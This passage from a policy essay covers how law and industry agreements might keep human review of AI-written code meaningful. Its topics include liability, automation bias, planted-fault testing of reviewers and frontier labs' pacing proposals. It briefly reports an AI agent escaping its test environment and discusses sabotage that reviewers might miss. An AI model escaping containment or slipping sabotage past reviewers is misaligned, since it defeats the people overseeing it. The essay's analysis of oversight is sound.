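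The definition also allows a tool to do the equivalent work. But if nobody checks the tool's output, the maker must first qualify the tool, which means producing evidence that it reliably does its job. This is difficult for a language model because its verdict on the same code can change between runs. Human checkers are therefore probably more secure here than elsewhere in software. A rival cannot gain by dropping them, since it would lose the approval it needs to sell the aircraft.

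### Making the company pay for the harm

A government can also let companies choose their own checks and make them pay when those checks fail. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive left unclear whether software by itself was a product. The new one explicitly covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

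An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely, the court can presume that the product was defective. The company cannot avoid this liability through its terms of sale. The company that sells the finished software is normally liable, whether its own staff or another company's agent wrote the code.

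The directive lets individuals claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. A patient injured by an error in a hospital's dosing software could claim. A shop could not claim if a software error left a day's orders out of an export, because its loss is purely commercial. A leak of medical records would not by itself support a claim under the directive, though the victims may have one under data protection law.

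In the earlier example, a defect cost the company $20,000 and other people $40,000, and the company stopped reviewing changes once the defect rate fell below 0.67%. If the company were liable for half of other people's losses, it would keep reviewing until the rate fell to 0.33%. This would close much of the gap between the company's loss and the total loss, without any rule about who reads the code.

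But this kind of liability rewards a company for catching defects, whether a person or an AI catches them. If an AI reviewer catches as many as a person at a tenth of the cost, the company should use the AI. Human reviewers keep the job only where they catch defects that AI reviewers miss.

Liability for negligence works differently, because the company pays only if it was careless. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei supporting this approach for AI companies, which would be responsible for harm "when they fail to exercise reasonable care". A record that an engineer approved a change could help a company show that it took care, even if the engineer barely looked at the change. Negligence law may therefore give companies more reason to keep a reviewer, but less reason to make sure the reviews are good.

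Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough. One reason is that a company can't pay out more than it has. In the earlier example of a rare $500 million disaster, reviewing a change was worth $1,500 to society but at most $15 to a company worth $5 million. If a law required the company to carry $100 million of insurance, and the premium matched the risk exactly, each review would save the company about $300 in premiums.

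Real premiums match risk much less precisely. An insurer that charges every software company the same price removes the reward for careful review, because the careful company pays for its rivals' defects. To charge by risk, the insurer would have to know how many defects each company's reviewers catch, which few companies know themselves.

### When required oversight becomes a formality

Rules requiring human involvement in decisions made with AI are already widespread. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that have them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee governments' automated decisions, and found two problems. People mostly can't do what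 the policies expect of them, since they tend to defer to the algorithm or overrule it in the wrong cases. The policies also make faulty algorithms look safe, so agencies adopt systems they should have rejected.

Green studied decisions about people, such as who receives benefits or bail, rather than code review. A code reviewer can run tests and undo a bad change, which makes the job easier than predicting whether a defendant will flee. But the first problem he described has close parallels in software. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, and this would have fully complied with any law that only required a person to approve each command.

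To address over-reliance, the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to stay aware of the risk of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output" (European Commission, *Article 14*). *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this clause is hard to enforce and that its focus on makers neglects other causes, such as the setting in which people work. For example, a reviewer who understands the risk can still have too many changes to check carefully, because the employer, not the agent's maker, sets the workload.

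In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares a person in an automated system, such as this reviewer, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After an accident, the person takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Operators took much of the blame for not realising that a valve was stuck open, but the light on their panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.

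The manager who signs for card-payment code that only programs have read is in a similar position. Besides raising a problem of fairness, a required signature can weaken the incentive that liability is supposed to create. If the blame falls on the manager, the company may suffer less damage to its reputation and have less reason to fix the process.

Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. American rules now put a similar burden on large railroads that want one-person crews. Under Green's approach, a software company would have to show that its reviewers catch faults before relying on them as a safeguard.

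### Testing whether a reviewer is effective

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between checklists and experiments as evidence. Checklists take less time and money but may not show whether oversight works. Experiments can measure that, but they depend on the setting.

A law can demand more than a checklist, as US rules for medical laboratories do. Congress tightened these rules in 1988 after press reports that overworked technicians were missing signs of cervical cancer. A technician may now examine at most 100 slides a day. The laboratory must recheck at least 10% of the cases technicians judged normal, and each technician takes a yearly test on slides with known answers. Code varies much more than slides do, but each of these measures has an equivalent in code review.

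The simplest rule is a workload limit. Cohen advises reading at most 400 lines at a time, so three sessions a day would set the limit at 1,200 lines, and the approval system could refuse approvals beyond that. The limit makes careful review possible but can't guarantee it, because a reviewer could still leave a change open on the screen without reading it. It also makes a shortage of reviewers obvious, because unread changes pile up in a queue where managers can see them instead of being approved and released.

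Requiring reviewers to record their reasons helps a little more. Before showing the reviewer the agent's summary, a company could ask them to write down what the change does and what they checked. For the shop's fix, a useful entry would explain why the old test's expected total was wrong. An auditor who found only "Looks good" could infer that the reviewer had probably not examined the rewritten test. But a reviewer can have an AI write a convincing entry within seconds, so somebody would have to question reviewers afterwards about a few of their entries.

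Planting faults directly tests whether reviewers catch them. Airports already use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. A software company could reintroduce faults from its own history and have a program block those changes from merging even if the reviewer approves them. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each change can read 32 in a day, so one planted fault a day would take about 3% of the reviewer's time.

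Planted faults may also keep reviewers alert. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching cluttered pictures missed 7% of the target objects when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading code is a different task, but faults in a good agent's work are also rare. If the same effect occurs in code review, planted faults should help reviewers notice real ones, and a company that stops planting them after a one-month test can't assume that the catch rate will stay the same.

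Estimating a catch rate reliably takes a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20, the true rate could be from about 15% to 52%. If a team catches 60 of 200, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%. Ten reviewers who each get one planted error a day would reach 200 in four working weeks. That is enough to judge the team, but each reviewer would have seen only 20, which is too few to rank them individually.

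A company that plants faults to test its human reviewers should also measure false alarms by mixing in changes it knows to be sound, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fault but be useless. A company that wants a good score can plant obvious faults, so an auditor or insurer could choose the faults instead and include some that the company's AI reviewers have already missed. The share of these missed faults that the human reviewer catches shows what that person adds to the automated checks.

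The same test can measure an AI reviewer. If a law required a minimum catch rate instead of a human signature, companies could replace human reviewers wherever AI did better. This may well be an improvement for ordinary bugs. It is riskier for sabotage, because testers can only plant kinds of attack that someone has already thought of, and a good score on those is weak evidence that the reviewer would catch a new kind.

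### What AI companies have proposed to each other

Rules for software buyers and sellers mostly don't cover the code that AI companies write for their own use. Some of that code trains and tests the next model, so a hidden fault in it could weaken the checks on a system that millions of people later use. These companies compete closely, and in late 2026 their leaders proposed limits that would apply to all of them.

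On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Under the proposal, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

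OpenAI argues that companies need to follow the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. In September, after an agent had escaped from its test environment, OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost". But its proposal doesn't specify what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In the earlier two-firm game, an agreement that nobody checks lasts only if neither firm gains by breaking it, or if each can see what the other is doing. OpenAI's statement that the pause hurt it competitively suggests that a company would gain by breaking the proposed rules.

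Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He argued that AI companies "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which means AI building better AI with nobody supervising. He published Anthropic's figures for the measure OpenAI had suggested, how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He welcomed the idea of shared measures but said this one had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

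The measure is particularly poor for coding because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems. A company could stay within the limit and still train a much better coding agent. The limit might even encourage companies to put more effort into this stage, which would make agents improve faster.

Neither text would require a person to read any particular change. OpenAI's proposal comes closer, because a company that could no longer monitor its agents would have to stop at the next limit. How much human oversight that preserves depends on what counts as monitoring. Engineers who review a sample of changes in depth and engineers who glance at an automated monitor's daily summary could both claim to be monitoring the agents.

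*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law for frontier AI companies based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on capability. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, testers could block a company's internal training as well as its releases. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

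The waiting period could give engineers time to learn what mistakes a new agent makes before they have to review its work on the next model. Two weeks is probably too short to learn much about rare faults. Older agents would also keep writing code during the wait, and nobody would have to read it.

The evaluators inside the companies could matter more for code review. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* publishes figures on how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor them. If rivals did the same, each could see whether the others were still supervising their agents. OpenAI's proposal doesn't provide for this. The figures would be most useful if the evaluators planted faults themselves and reported what share was caught.

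The agreements that exist so far are weaker. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September 2026 White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed voluntarily. A stricter private agreement could conflict with competition law, which restricts deals between rivals to hold back their products, so the companies have a good reason to want legislation.

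Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and OpenAI's proposal is also aimed at AI developers. A bank, hospital or online shop using these companies' agents could still merge code that nobody had read, if its auditors and contracts allowed it and it accepted the risk of being sued.
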